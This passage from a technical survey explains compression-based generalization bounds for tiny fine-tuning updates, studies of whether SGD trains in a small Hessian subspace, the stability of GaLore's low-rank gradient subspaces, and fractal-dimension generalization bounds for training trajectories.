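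(1 + 1/√n) √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

where n is the number of answers sampled per problem. The formula shows why the number of parameters is not enough. If we stored RoBERTa-Large's 207 numbers for MRPC at 32 bits each, the square root would be about 0.79, a penalty of 79 percentage points. The 774 numbers for QQP would give a penalty of about 15 points, because QQP has a hundred times as many examples.

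To shorten the description, Zhu and colleagues trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA and reinforcement learning, taught a TinyLoRA student to imitate it, and rounded each of the student's 3,984 numbers to one of five values. The bound does not depend on how they found the update, so the teacher's millions of parameters do not count toward it. The final descriptions were between 3,426 and 7,987 bits long.

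The student for mathematics needed 7,726 bits and had 456,285 training problems, which gives a penalty of about 9 points. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 of these problems, which adds another 2 points. Without the rounding, at 16 bits per number, the main penalty would have been about 25 points.

They applied the method to Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's. The largest improvement was in database queries, where the untrained model scored only about 4%. Some of that improvement may come from learning the required format, because the scoring accepted only queries inside a particular pair of tags.

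These guarantees cover new problems from the same distribution as the training problems. Held-out data is much more efficient for practical testing, since 4,096 unseen problems would give a guarantee within about 2 points of the measured accuracy, however large the update. The compression bound is more useful for explaining why a model with billions of weights need not overfit when its update is this short.

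The same formula applies to the 13 numbers trained on GSM8K. With 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 64 answers per problem, the penalty is about 12 points. If the model's accuracy on the training problems were 91%, the guarantee would be about 79%, which is above the 76% baseline but below the 88.2% one. The guarantee requires that the pretrained model was chosen independently of the training problems. It fails if Qwen saw them during pretraining, because the 208 bits would then not describe everything it learned from them.

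## Do gradient steps stay in a small subspace?

A network can often learn inside a random subspace, but this does not show which directions it uses when all its weights are free to change. In 2018, researchers found that most of the gradient soon lies along a few eigenvectors of the Hessian, which suggested that training takes place in the small subspace they span. Later experiments confirmed that the gradient concentrates there, but steps confined to this subspace soon stopped lowering the loss.

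### Concentration in the dominant subspace

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, studied networks that sort inputs into k classes. Earlier work had found that the Hessian of such a network has about k large eigenvalues, clearly separated from a great many small ones. They therefore defined the dominant subspace as the span of the top k eigenvectors and measured the share of the gradient's squared length inside it:

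f = |Pg|² / |g|²

where g is the gradient and P is the projection onto the dominant subspace. For a random direction, f would average k/D, where D is the number of weights. One of their networks, which classified MNIST digits into ten classes, had about 90,000 weights, so a random direction would have an f of about 0.01%. The measured value started small and rose close to 1 early in training. The same happened in two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

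Gur-Ari and colleagues trained these networks on batches of 64 examples but computed g and the Hessian H from the whole training set. The concentration is therefore not due to sampling error in the measured gradient.

Because the eigenvectors take a lot of computation to find, they also measured the cosine of the angle between g and Hg, which takes less. If the bulk eigenvalues were exactly zero, Hg would lie entirely in the dominant subspace, and this cosine could not exceed √f. A cosine of 0.86 would then mean that f is at least 0.74. Across nine combinations of data, network and training settings, the average cosine ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. Networks trained on random labels had the lowest values, but these were still high, so the gradient concentrates even when there is no general pattern to learn.

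The dominant subspace also changed slowly. Gur-Ari and colleagues took the top ten eigenvectors at a later step and measured how much of their squared length lay in the dominant subspace from an earlier step. After about the first 100 steps, this overlap stayed large over long stretches of training, although the individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within the subspace. The subspace spanned by the next ten eigenvectors, however, soon changed.

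They then gave a simple argument for why training might happen in the dominant subspace. A very small step against the gradient changes the loss by about −η|g|², where η is the learning rate. If f is 0.95, a step that uses only the dominant part of the gradient should achieve 95% of this reduction. The argument brings together three claims that need separate evidence:

- **Concentration:** at a given step, most of the gradient lies in a small subspace.
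- **Stability:** that subspace stays much the same from step to step.
- **Learning:** movement within that subspace lowers the loss over many steps.

Gur-Ari and colleagues measured how concentrated the gradient is in a small subspace and how stable that subspace is during training. They inferred that learning happens in the subspace but did not measure this directly, and they worded the conclusion cautiously. The inference depends on a linear approximation that holds for one sufficiently small step.

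### Training with one part of the gradient removed

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the claim about learning directly. They first trained each network with ordinary SGD until the gradient was well aligned with the dominant subspace. They then switched to one of two restricted versions:

Dom-SGD: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η P gₜ

Bulk-SGD: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η (I − P) gₜ

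Here gₜ is the gradient estimated from a batch and I is the identity matrix. Bulk-SGD removes the dominant part of each step. P was recomputed at every step.

Their alignment measure is χ = |Pg| / |g|, the square root of Gur-Ari and colleagues' f. They switched when a running average of χ passed 0.95. At that value, the dominant part accounts for 90% of the gradient's squared length, but the bulk part is still 31% as long as the whole gradient.

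The main experiments used a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small transformer on 1,000 film-review sentences. In all three, Dom-SGD stopped reducing the training loss and slowly raised it. Bulk-SGD reduced the loss about as well as ordinary SGD. The networks still had more to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was only about 53% for the convolutional network and about 69% for the transformer. Dom-SGD also failed with cross-entropy loss and in two standard image architectures.

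Song and colleagues traced the alignment to the randomness of SGD. When they switched from batches of 50 to the full training set, with the same small learning rate, χ fell quickly to almost 0, and it returned to almost 1 when they switched back. Although their gradients pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, the two methods followed nearly the same path through weight space, and the distance between them was much smaller than the distance either had travelled.

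Alignment can persist with full-batch training, however. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so steps overshoot by a growing amount once λ exceeds 2/η. With a large learning rate, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian typically rises to about this limit and stays near it, which is called the edge of stability. When Song and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1, the largest eigenvalue levelled off near 20 and χ rose sharply to nearly 1 without any sampling noise. The gradient then points mostly across the valley because the weights keep jumping from one side to the other. Steps in the dominant subspace still failed to reduce the loss, while steps in the bulk subspace still reduced it.

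### A steep valley in two dimensions

Song and colleagues explain these results with a loss that has only two weights:

L(x, y) = (1000x² + y²) / 2

The curvature is 1,000 along x and 1 along y, so x is the dominant direction and y is the bulk. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (1000 × 0.01, 0.5) = (10, 0.5). Its length is 10.01, and its x component is 99.9% as long. But x contributes 0.05 to the loss and y contributes 0.125, so only 29% of the loss comes from x. Dom-SGD would leave y at 0.5, so the loss could never fall below 0.125.

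To imitate random batches, Song and colleagues randomly added either 100xy or −100xy to the loss at each step, so the added terms cancel on average. With a learning rate of 0.0001, each step shrinks x by 10%, while the noise moves it by 0.01y in either direction. When y is 0.5, these effects balance, and x is typically about 0.011 from zero. The point (0.01, 0.5) is therefore typical for SGD, and the gradient there points almost entirely along x because noise keeps pushing the weights up the steep sides of the valley.

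Without the noise, x would shrink to almost nothing within 100 steps while y fell by only 1%. The gradient would then point along y, as it did in the networks when Song and colleagues switched to the full training set.

The quadratic explains why dominant steps fail, but it explains less well why bulk steps match ordinary SGD. Bulk-SGD would leave x at 0.01, so the loss could not fall below 0.05. Ordinary SGD could go lower because its noise shrinks as y does. In the real networks, this leftover loss was evidently too small to matter over the period Song and colleagues studied.

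The example also shows how their result is compatible with the earlier finding that networks can train in the subspace spanned by a few principal components of a previous weight trajectory. In this valley, the trajectory's first principal component would lie close to y, the direction of travel, while the top Hessian eigenvector is x.

Real gradient noise also seems to be strongest in directions of high curvature. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) compared the Hessian with the second moment of the stochastic gradients, which measures how large the gradients of different batches are in each direction. The two matrices had closely aligned top ten eigenvectors, but their eigenvalues were distributed differently.

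### How step size produces the alignment

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, asked which step sizes make dominant steps harmful. For a quadratic loss, we can work out the answer one direction at a time. If a direction has curvature λ and gradient g, and the gradient noise has variance κ², the expected change in the loss after one step is

−ηg² + ½η²λ(g² + κ²)

The first term is the reduction in loss that follows from Gur-Ari and colleagues' argument. The second is the increase in loss from overshooting and noise, which their linear approximation leaves out. The loss falls on average only if η is below 2g² / (λ(g² + κ²)).

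At (0.01, 0.5), the noise has a standard deviation of 50 along x and 1 along y.

| Direction | Curvature | Gradient | Noise variance | Largest useful step size | Expected change in loss at η = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (dominant) | 1,000 | 10 | 2,500 | 0.000077 | +0.003 |
| y (bulk) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.000025 |

For any learning rate between 0.000077 and 0.4, dominant steps raise the loss on average and bulk steps lower it. Deng and colleagues prove that such a range exists for quadratic losses whose dominant curvatures are large enough compared with the bulk ones.

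They also explain why the alignment settles at a high value. While alignment is low, steps above a critical size raise it and smaller steps lower it. Once alignment is very high, it falls on average whatever the step size. It therefore tends to settle just below 1, and it gets closer to 1 as the ratio of dominant to bulk curvature increases.

These results give a precise mechanism, but only for a simplified setting. The loss is quadratic, so the dominant subspace never moves, and the noise is Gaussian. The alignment theorems also assume that the dominant directions make up a fixed fraction of all directions as the number of weights grows, which is very different from ten directions out of 90,000.

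### Can a network train in the bulk subspace alone?

Song and colleagues switched to Bulk-SGD partway through training. Zakarin and Singh (2025) used it from the start in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, removing the component along the top k Hessian eigenvectors from every step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and k = 10, test accuracy was between 38.6% and 39.0%, compared with 39.7% for ordinary SGD. With a learning rate of 0.1 and k = 20, it was between 19.9% and 32.5%, compared with 40.8%.

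The drop reflects a wider problem with Bulk-SGD, which often diverges at large learning rates. The largest Hessian eigenvalues level off under ordinary SGD but keep rising under Bulk-SGD, as do the eigenvalues outside the removed subspace. Bulk steps probably become unstable once an eigenvalue outside that subspace passes 2/η. Song and colleagues had also found that dominant steps lower the largest eigenvalue and that removing them makes it rise faster. The dominant part of the gradient therefore seems to help stabilize training even though it does little to reduce the loss.

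Dominant steps do reduce the loss very early in training. When Zakarin and Singh switched to Dom-SGD at step 30, the network kept improving until about step 50, while Bulk-SGD was slower than usual over those steps. This fits the valley picture, in which the weights must first descend the valley's steep sides.

Zakarin and Singh also trained networks with different weightings of the dominant and bulk parts. More weight on the bulk part gave a lower training loss, but the runs with the highest test accuracies gave relatively more weight to the dominant part. The claim that learning happens in the bulk subspace is therefore about training loss and may not hold for performance on new data.

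*BSFA* (2025) rescaled the dominant and bulk parts separately after 4,000 steps of SGD to test how each affects training speed. Rescaling the dominant part made little difference to how fast the loss fell, while rescaling the bulk part made a large difference.

This may be one reason why popular optimizers work well. Song and colleagues computed an effective learning rate for each part of the gradient by measuring how far the weights moved against that part, relative to its size. For a small transformer trained on full batches, they found these averages over the first 1,000 steps:

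| Optimizer | Dominant subspace | Bulk subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.467 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.66 |

Momentum adds up recent gradients. With the usual setting of 0.9, a gradient that keeps the same direction has about ten times its original effect, while gradients that keep reversing across a valley largely cancel out. Among these optimizers, those with a higher effective learning rate in the bulk subspace tended to train faster. The optimizers also differ in other ways, so this correlation alone doesn't establish a cause, but the rescaling experiment in *BSFA* supports a causal link.

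Bulk-SGD's success is consistent with Belrose and Scherlis's results in the last section, because they use "bulk" to mean a different set of directions.

### Choosing eigenvectors by gradient energy

AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, agree that the steepest directions are the wrong ones to keep, but argue that training does not need the whole bulk subspace either. They propose ranking the Hessian's eigenvectors by how much of the gradient each contains. The score of eigenvector vᵢ is

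aᵢ = (g · vᵢ)² / |g|²

The scores add up to 1. At each step, their method keeps the smallest set of eigenvectors whose total score reaches a threshold, such as 95%, and discards the rest of the gradient.

They tested it on small networks that learn to solve differential equations. The network for a wave equation had 1,981 weights, and the selected eigenvectors were a small fraction of the total. These eigenvectors came from both ends of the spectrum, including some with curvature near zero.

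| Step size | Error, all directions | Error, 95% of gradient | Error, 99% of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.233 | 0.309 | 0.307 |
| Backtracking line search | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| Wolfe line search | 0.157 | 0.181 | 0.167 |

A line search tries several step sizes and accepts one that lowers the loss enough. With the 95% threshold, restricted runs that used a line search had errors 15% to 21% higher than unrestricted training, although AliAhmad and Shukla describe such runs as matching it. Each result comes from a single random seed.

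With a fixed step size, the loss spiked near iteration 5,000. After that, the method kept mostly the top eigenvector, and the restricted run made little further progress. The two-weight valley shows why this can happen. At (0.01, 0.5), x scores 0.9975 and y scores 0.0025, so a threshold of 95% or 99% keeps only x, as Dom-SGD would. A full-batch line search avoids this by rejecting steps that overshoot, so x settles and the gradient turns towards y.

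Choosing a new subspace at every step also weakens the conclusion about dimension, because any single step of ordinary gradient descent already lies in a one-dimensional subspace, the line along the gradient. The experiment shows that relatively few Hessian eigenvectors can describe the gradient at each step, but it does not show that the whole run stays in a small subspace. The method also requires the full Hessian and its eigenvectors at every step, so it is useful for studying training but impractical as an optimizer for large networks.

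### Low-rank gradients in language models

Language-model researchers usually check whether the gradient of each weight matrix is low-dimensional separately, without computing the Hessian. The gradient of an m × n weight matrix is an m × n matrix G, and the singular value decomposition of G shows whether a few directions account for most of it.

GaLore, an optimizer that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this structure to save memory. The standard optimizer, Adam, stores two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. GaLore stores them only for a compressed gradient:

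1. Compute the r leading left singular vectors of G and store them as the columns of an m × r matrix U.
2. At each step, compress the gradient to UᵀG, which has r rows instead of m.
3. Apply Adam to the compressed gradient, then multiply the result by U to get an update for the full matrix.
4. After T steps, compute a new U from the current gradient.

For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, Adam stores 8.4 million numbers, while GaLore with r = 128 stores about 790,000, including U. GaLore's subspace is still much larger than the dominant subspace of the Hessian, because UᵀG has 262,144 entries that can vary freely.

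*No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) found that most of G's leading subspace depends on which examples are in the batch. It tested the natural justification for GaLore, which is that this subspace is meaningful and drifts slowly, so that each new U is a small update of the last.

### Two halves of one batch

Thomas measured the distance between two r-dimensional subspaces through the r angles θ₁, ..., θᵣ between them. As a share of its maximum, the distance is

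√(1 − average of cos θᵢ)

It is 0 if the subspaces are identical and 1 if every direction in one is perpendicular to the whole of the other.

In Pythia-160M with r = 128, the subspace appeared to move by 0.74 of the maximum distance between one refresh and the next, but nearly all of this could be sampling error rather than rotation during training. Thomas kept the weights fixed, split a batch into two halves, and computed the subspace from each half. The distance between the two subspaces was 0.73.

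The match is less exact earlier in training. At step 1,000 the distance between halves was 0.65, so some of the movement at that stage may be real. Each half also contained only eight sequences of 512 tokens.

Thomas then estimated how many of the 128 directions the two halves shared by adding up the squared cosines of the angles. The sum averaged about 39 over four weight matrices. But two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a w-dimensional space also overlap, with an expected sum of 128²/w, which is about 21 for the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M. If 25 directions matched exactly and the rest were random, the expected sum would also be about 39, so the number of reproducible directions may be closer to 25.

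This correction also affects the comparison between models. Thomas reports that the shared part shrinks as models grow, but the overlap expected by chance also shrinks as models get wider. The values below for random subspaces follow from each model's width.

| Pythia model | Width | Distance between halves | Distance between random subspaces | Shared directions | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
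| 70M | 512 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 50 | 32 |
| 160M | 768 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 38 | 21 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 33 | 16 |
| 1B | 2,048 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 25 | 8 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 25 | 6 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 21 | 4 |

The number of shared directions falls from 50 to 21, but the excess over chance stays between 17 and 19, so much of the apparent drop comes from the width of the models. Most of the 128 directions are not reproducible in any of these models, so the main finding still holds. Thomas found the same in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, while a vision transformer shared more directions, with a score of 76.

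A comparison with random subspaces also casts doubt on one of the other measurements. Thomas reports that the subspace moved by 97% of the maximum distance at each refresh during training of Pythia-1B. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would be only about 89% of the maximum apart, and sampling error alone should not produce a larger distance. The split-batch comparison is therefore safer evidence.

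### The missing gap

A leading subspace is easy to estimate when a clear gap separates the singular values inside it from those outside. Suppose a 2×2 matrix has singular values 2 and 1 on its diagonal, and noise adds 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries. The leading direction turns by 0.6 degrees. If the singular values are 1.005 and 1, the same noise turns it by 38 degrees.

The gradients that Thomas measured are like the second case. The largest singular values, at most about 20 of them, account for half of the sum of squared singular values. The rest decline smoothly, and the 128th is only about 0.5% larger than the 129th. A cutoff at r = 128 therefore separates directions of almost equal strength, and a slightly different batch changes which ones are kept.

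Averaging over more examples reduces the noise but does not create a gap in the singular values, because the underlying signal has none. If the small singular values were pure noise, averaging N batches would shrink them in proportion to 1/√N, or by a factor of 8 for N = 64. They shrank roughly in proportion to N^(−1/4), or by a factor of about 2.8, so most of this tail seems to be real signal, spread across many directions in steadily decreasing amounts. With N = 64, the distance between two estimates was still 71% to 76% of its original value in the four models tested.

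Thomas's conclusion that no amount of averaging would make the subspace well defined goes somewhat beyond the evidence. With unlimited data, the noise would vanish and even a gap of 0.5% would determine the subspace exactly. The largest average covered 64 batches of 4,096 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens, so the experiment shows only that averaging is inefficient.

### Why do other studies find stable subspaces?

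Gur-Ari and colleagues found a stable subspace, but they used the full training set and placed their cutoff at a gap in the eigenvalues, after about as many eigenvectors as there are classes. The next ten eigenvectors, which have no such gap, did not form a stable subspace. The two studies examine different matrices, but both find a few stable directions followed by others that are hard to identify reliably.

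Other reports of stability concern GaLore's own subspace. Thomas argues that they measured quantities that can look stable even when most of the subspace is changing. A plot of the angles between successive subspaces may show many small angles, even though the large ones account for most of the total distance. If 40 of 128 directions match perfectly and the other 88 are perpendicular, the distance is 83% of the maximum. Some methods update their estimate of the subspace gradually instead of recomputing it, so successive estimates will be similar whether or not the gradient has a stable subspace.

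A subspace can also change while the share of the gradient it captures stays nearly constant. GaLore's subspace held between 67% and 73% of the gradient's squared length throughout the training of Pythia-1B. The few strongest directions account for much of this share, and the rest of the subspace can be made up of any of many directions of similar strength.

This helps explain why GaLore works without a fixed subspace. Each new U captures a similar share of the gradient, and changing U lets the weights move in directions that the previous one excluded. In a run of 40,000 steps with a refresh every 160, GaLore chooses a subspace 250 times, so the whole run is not confined to 128 directions per matrix.

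The changes do cause a practical problem, because Adam's running averages refer to the old directions after each refresh. By default, its average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, which span several refreshes. Thomas compared ordinary GaLore with LDAdam, an optimizer that converts the averages to the new directions. On Pythia-1B, LDAdam lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 22.1 to 18.7. Shortening GaLore's average to about 100 steps lowered perplexity to 19.3. LDAdam also reuses the part of the gradient that the projection discards, so the comparison does not show how much of its gain comes from converting the averages. Averaging the subspace over up to 10,000 steps to stabilize it did not noticeably improve perplexity.

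The gradient directions that change from batch to batch appear to contribute to learning, as does the bulk subspace of the Hessian. In a single-seed test on Pythia-1B, reducing GaLore's r from 128 to 64, which saves memory, raised perplexity from 27.9 to 29.8, even though 64 is still well above the number of reproducible directions.

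## Does the fractal dimension of a trajectory predict generalization?

A trajectory can have a low fractal dimension even if it spans many directions, as measured by PCA. A random walk in a million dimensions moves in a new direction at every step, but its continuous-time limit, Brownian motion, has a Hausdorff dimension of only 2. Since 2020, researchers have proved bounds on the generalization gap (the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data) that use such a dimension in place of the number of weights. However, the dimensions they measure do not reliably predict the gap, and part of the correlation seems to come from the learning rate, which affects both.

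### From covering a set to bounding the gap

Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that we pick N weight vectors before seeing any data. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average loss on n training examples can stray from its true value. With probability at least 1 − γ, the gap for all N vectors is at most

√[(ln N + ln(1/γ)) / 2n]

We can cover an infinite set of weight vectors with balls of radius δ and check only their centres. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, this adds an error of at most 2Lδ. The number of balls, N, grows like δ⁻ᵈ as δ shrinks, where d is the box-counting dimension. With δ = 1/(L√n), ln N is about (d/2) ln(nL²), so the generalization gap is roughly at most √(d ln(nL²)/(4n)). The bound is useless if d equals the number of weights in the network, but d could be tiny if the set contains only the weight vectors reached during training.

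The difficulty is that training chooses its path after seeing the data. Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, handled this with an extra assumption. They modelled SGD as a continuous-time process whose noise can be heavy-tailed, meaning that it occasionally makes very large jumps. In the simplest case, the Hausdorff dimension of the path equals the tail index, a number up to 2 that falls as large jumps become more common. For large enough n, they proved that with probability at least 1 − γ, every point on a path of dimension d has a gap of at most

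2B √{[(d + 1) ln²(nL²) + ln(7M/γ)] / n}

The result needs three assumptions:

- The loss lies between 0 and B and changes by at most L per unit of distance.
- The path stays in a bounded region and is regular enough for its Hausdorff and box-counting dimensions to agree.
- The path depends only weakly on the data. If E is an event about the training errors and F is an event about which small regions the path visits, then P(E and F) ≤ M P(E) P(F).

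With 50,000 examples, B = L = M = 1 and γ = 0.05, the bound is 14 percentage points for d = 1 and 17 for d = 2, so the dimension makes little difference within the range this model allows. The constant M could matter far more, because the bound becomes vacuous once ln M exceeds n/4. M = 1 would mean that the path is independent of the data and the network has learned nothing. Şimşekli and colleagues acknowledge that the weak-dependence assumption is hard to verify.

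The experiments testing this idea used VGG image classifiers with 4 to 19 layers and 1.3 to 20 million weights. They estimated the tail index of the noise instead of measuring the dimension of the path. The index correlated strongly with the generalization gap, and the 4-layer network had the highest index and the largest gap despite having far fewer weights than the others.

### SGD on a Cantor set

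SGD takes discrete steps, which are often too large for a continuous process to approximate well. Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues (2021) analysed these steps directly in *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*. Each batch defines a map from the current weights to the next, and SGD picks one of these maps at random at every step.

Their simplest example has one weight w and two training examples, with losses w²/2 and w²/2 − w. With a batch size of 1 and a step size of 2/3, each step sends w to either w/3 or w/3 + 2/3. If w starts between 0 and 1, one step puts it in the first or last third of that interval, two steps put it in the first or last third of one of those thirds, and so on. In the long run, w moves around the Cantor set, whose dimension is ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63. With a step size of 1/3, the two ranges that w can land in after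 one step overlap, and w can reach the whole interval.

Camuto and colleagues proved a similar bound for weights drawn from the distribution that SGD settles into, using the dimension of that distribution. They assume that the steps contract distances on average and that the pointwise dimension exists almost everywhere. They also need the constant M. For least-squares regression with weight penalty λ, learning rate η, batch size b and small enough steps, they showed that the dimension is at most

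ln(n/b) / ln(1/(1 − ηλ))

The dimension given by this formula falls as the batch size grows and reaches zero when every batch contains the whole dataset, because SGD then converges to a single point. But that point depends entirely on the data, so M can become arbitrarily large. With 1,000 batches and ηλ = 0.001, the formula gives a dimension of about 6,900, which is far too high for a useful bound with 50,000 examples.

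The contraction assumption is doubtful for large networks without weight decay, because the loss on a batch usually has directions of zero or negative curvature, and a step of SGD does not contract distances along them. In experiments on neural networks, Camuto and colleagues computed a related quantity from the Hessians of the batch losses, and it correlated positively with the generalization gap in every architecture they tried.

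### Extrapolating from a finite list

A saved trajectory is a finite list of weight vectors, and any finite set has fractal dimension zero. Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023) acknowledge this in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions* and treat the list as an approximation to a fuller path. Any value above zero is therefore an extrapolation from the distances between the saved vectors to smaller distances that don't occur in the list.

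Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, based their extrapolation on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight edges that connects all the points. The persistent homology dimension, which they define through such trees, equals the box-counting dimension for any bounded set, so they could drop one of the regularity assumptions. Their method has four steps:

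1. Draw n weight vectors at random from the last part of training.
2. Add up the lengths of the edges in their minimum spanning tree.
3. Repeat for larger and larger n.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the total length against the logarithm of n. If its slope is m, the estimated dimension is 1/(1 − m).

To see why this works, suppose n points fill a d-dimensional region evenly. Neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart, and the tree has n − 1 edges, so its total length grows like n^(1−1/d). In four dimensions, 16 times as many points halve the spacing and make the tree 8 times as long. The slope of log length against log n is then ln 8/ln 16 = 0.75, which gives a dimension of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4.

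The theorem behind the method guarantees only that the length grows no faster than n^(1−1/d). Even if the slope stayed at m as the sample grew indefinitely, this would prove only that the dimension is at least 1/(1 − m), but a generalization bound requires an upper limit on the dimension.

A random walk in many dimensions is a useful null model here too. If we take n evenly spaced points from K steps of length 1, consecutive points are about √(K/n) apart and the tree has length √(Kn), so the slope is 0.5 and the dimension is 2. The estimate changes once the walk has settled in a bowl, as in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process from the section on trajectories. With 5,000 steps and samples of 500 and 1,000 points, the estimated dimension is 2.1 if each step pulls the weights 1% of the way back to the minimum, and 3.0 if it pulls them 10%. Raising the learning rate tenfold would cause this increase,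 even though the model has no training data and therefore no generalization gap.

Birdal and colleagues first tested the method on simulated heavy-tailed processes in 128 dimensions, where the true dimension was between 1 and 2. It slightly overestimated the dimension but was more accurate than TwoNN. They then trained AlexNet, two fully connected networks and a nine-layer convolutional network on standard image datasets with various learning rates and batch sizes. They estimated the dimension of each trajectory from the last 1,000 weight vectors for AlexNet and the last 200 for the others. Networks with lower-dimensional trajectories generally had higher test accuracy and smaller generalization gaps, including when AlexNet was trained with other optimizers (Adam and RMSProp).

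For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, they report Kendall correlations between dimension and gap of 0.93 with a batch size of 64, 0.36 with 100 and 0.73 with 128. Kendall correlation measures how often two quantities rank pairs of runs in the same order. If there were no ties, dimension and gap did so for about 97%, 68% and 87% of pairs. At a fixed batch size, however, the runs differed mainly in their learning rates.

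### Measuring distance by the loss

Two networks can give identical outputs even when their weights are far apart. Dupuis and colleagues instead defined the distance between two weight vectors as the average absolute difference in their losses over the training examples. This definition also removes the need for L, the limit on how fast the loss changes, and L can be enormous in deep networks.

They computed the persistent homology dimension with both distances over grids of six learning rates and six batch sizes. The loss-based version had the higher average correlation with the generalization gap in every experiment. The rank correlation rose from 0.86 to 0.93 for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and from 0.40 to 0.77 for a seven-layer network that predicts California house prices. Their bounds still contain a term for how strongly the trajectory depends on the data, now expressed as mutual information.

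### Does the learning rate explain the correlation?

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) repeated these grid experiments in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*. They trained each network with plain SGD until it converged, then recorded 5,000 more steps. They also correlated the gap with two much simpler quantities, the length of the final weight vector and the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

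| Network and data | Dimension, weight distance | Dimension, loss distance | Length of weight vector | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

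The values are rank correlations with the gap. Most of the earlier results held up, but the loss-based correlation for AlexNet turned negative because several runs with high learning rates had very high dimensions and small gaps. Tan and colleagues could not explain why these runs differed from the earlier ones. For the classifiers, the ratio of two settings chosen before training predicted the gap better than either dimension did.

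They then computed partial correlations at each batch size by regressing both the dimension and the gap on the learning rate and correlating the residuals. For the five-layer MNIST network and weight distances, the partial correlation was 0.63 at a batch size of 32 but between −0.08 and 0.22 at the five larger sizes. For the seven-layer MNIST network and the loss-based dimension, it was positive at every batch size, between 0.30 and 0.82. On house prices, it was negative for both networks at every batch size from 99 upwards, between −0.18 and −0.82. At those batch sizes, a higher dimension went with a smaller gap once the learning rate was accounted for, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests.

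A regression can miss part of the learning rate's effect, so Tan and colleagues also shuffled results among runs with identical settings and tested whether this weakened the link between dimension and generalization gap. On MNIST, only 4 of 24 tests found a significant link, though with ten random seeds per setting, the other 20 could have missed a weak link. On house prices, 20 of 24 tests were significant, but the partial correlations were negative, so this is poor support for the theory. The learning rate therefore accounts for much, but perhaps not all, of the correlation on MNIST.

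### Poor starting points and double descent

Tan and colleagues also changed the generalization gap without changing the learning rate or batch size. They first trained networks to memorize random labels, then trained them on the correct labels starting from those weights. Networks trained this way fit the data but generalize poorly, so their trajectories should have higher dimensions if dimension predicts generalization. AlexNet's trajectories did, but for the five-layer MNIST network and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both versions of the dimension were lower than with a random start.

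A third experiment varied the width of the convolutional network on CIFAR-100. As the network got wider, its test accuracy rose, dipped and rose again, a pattern known as double descent. The dimension based on weight distances also showed double descent. But the generalization gap changed in only one direction over that range of widths, so neither version of the dimension tracked it. The dimension may therefore be related to test accuracy or to how well training converges, though this experiment used only three seeds.

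These failures do not contradict the theorems, which give only upper bounds. Tan and colleagues suggest that the mutual information term may sometimes dominate these bounds. That would be plausible for the networks that started by memorizing random labels, because their starting weights already depended on the training images.

### Bounds for finite trajectories

Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, accept that the fractal bounds do not apply to training in discrete steps. They stopped extrapolating and put the length of the minimum spanning tree itself, E, into the bound. Their proof uses a general framework for sets that depend on the data, from *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024). With probability at least 1 − γ, the largest gap on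 the trajectory is at most

2B √[2 ln(1 + KE)/n] + 2B/√n + 3B √[(I + ln(1/γ))/2n]

where K = 4L√n/B and I is the total mutual information between the data and the trajectory. They proved a similar bound using positive magnitude, which is based on an effective number of distinct points. Two points a distance r apart have a magnitude of 2/(1 + e⁻ʳ), which is close to 1 when they nearly coincide and close to 2 when they are far apart.

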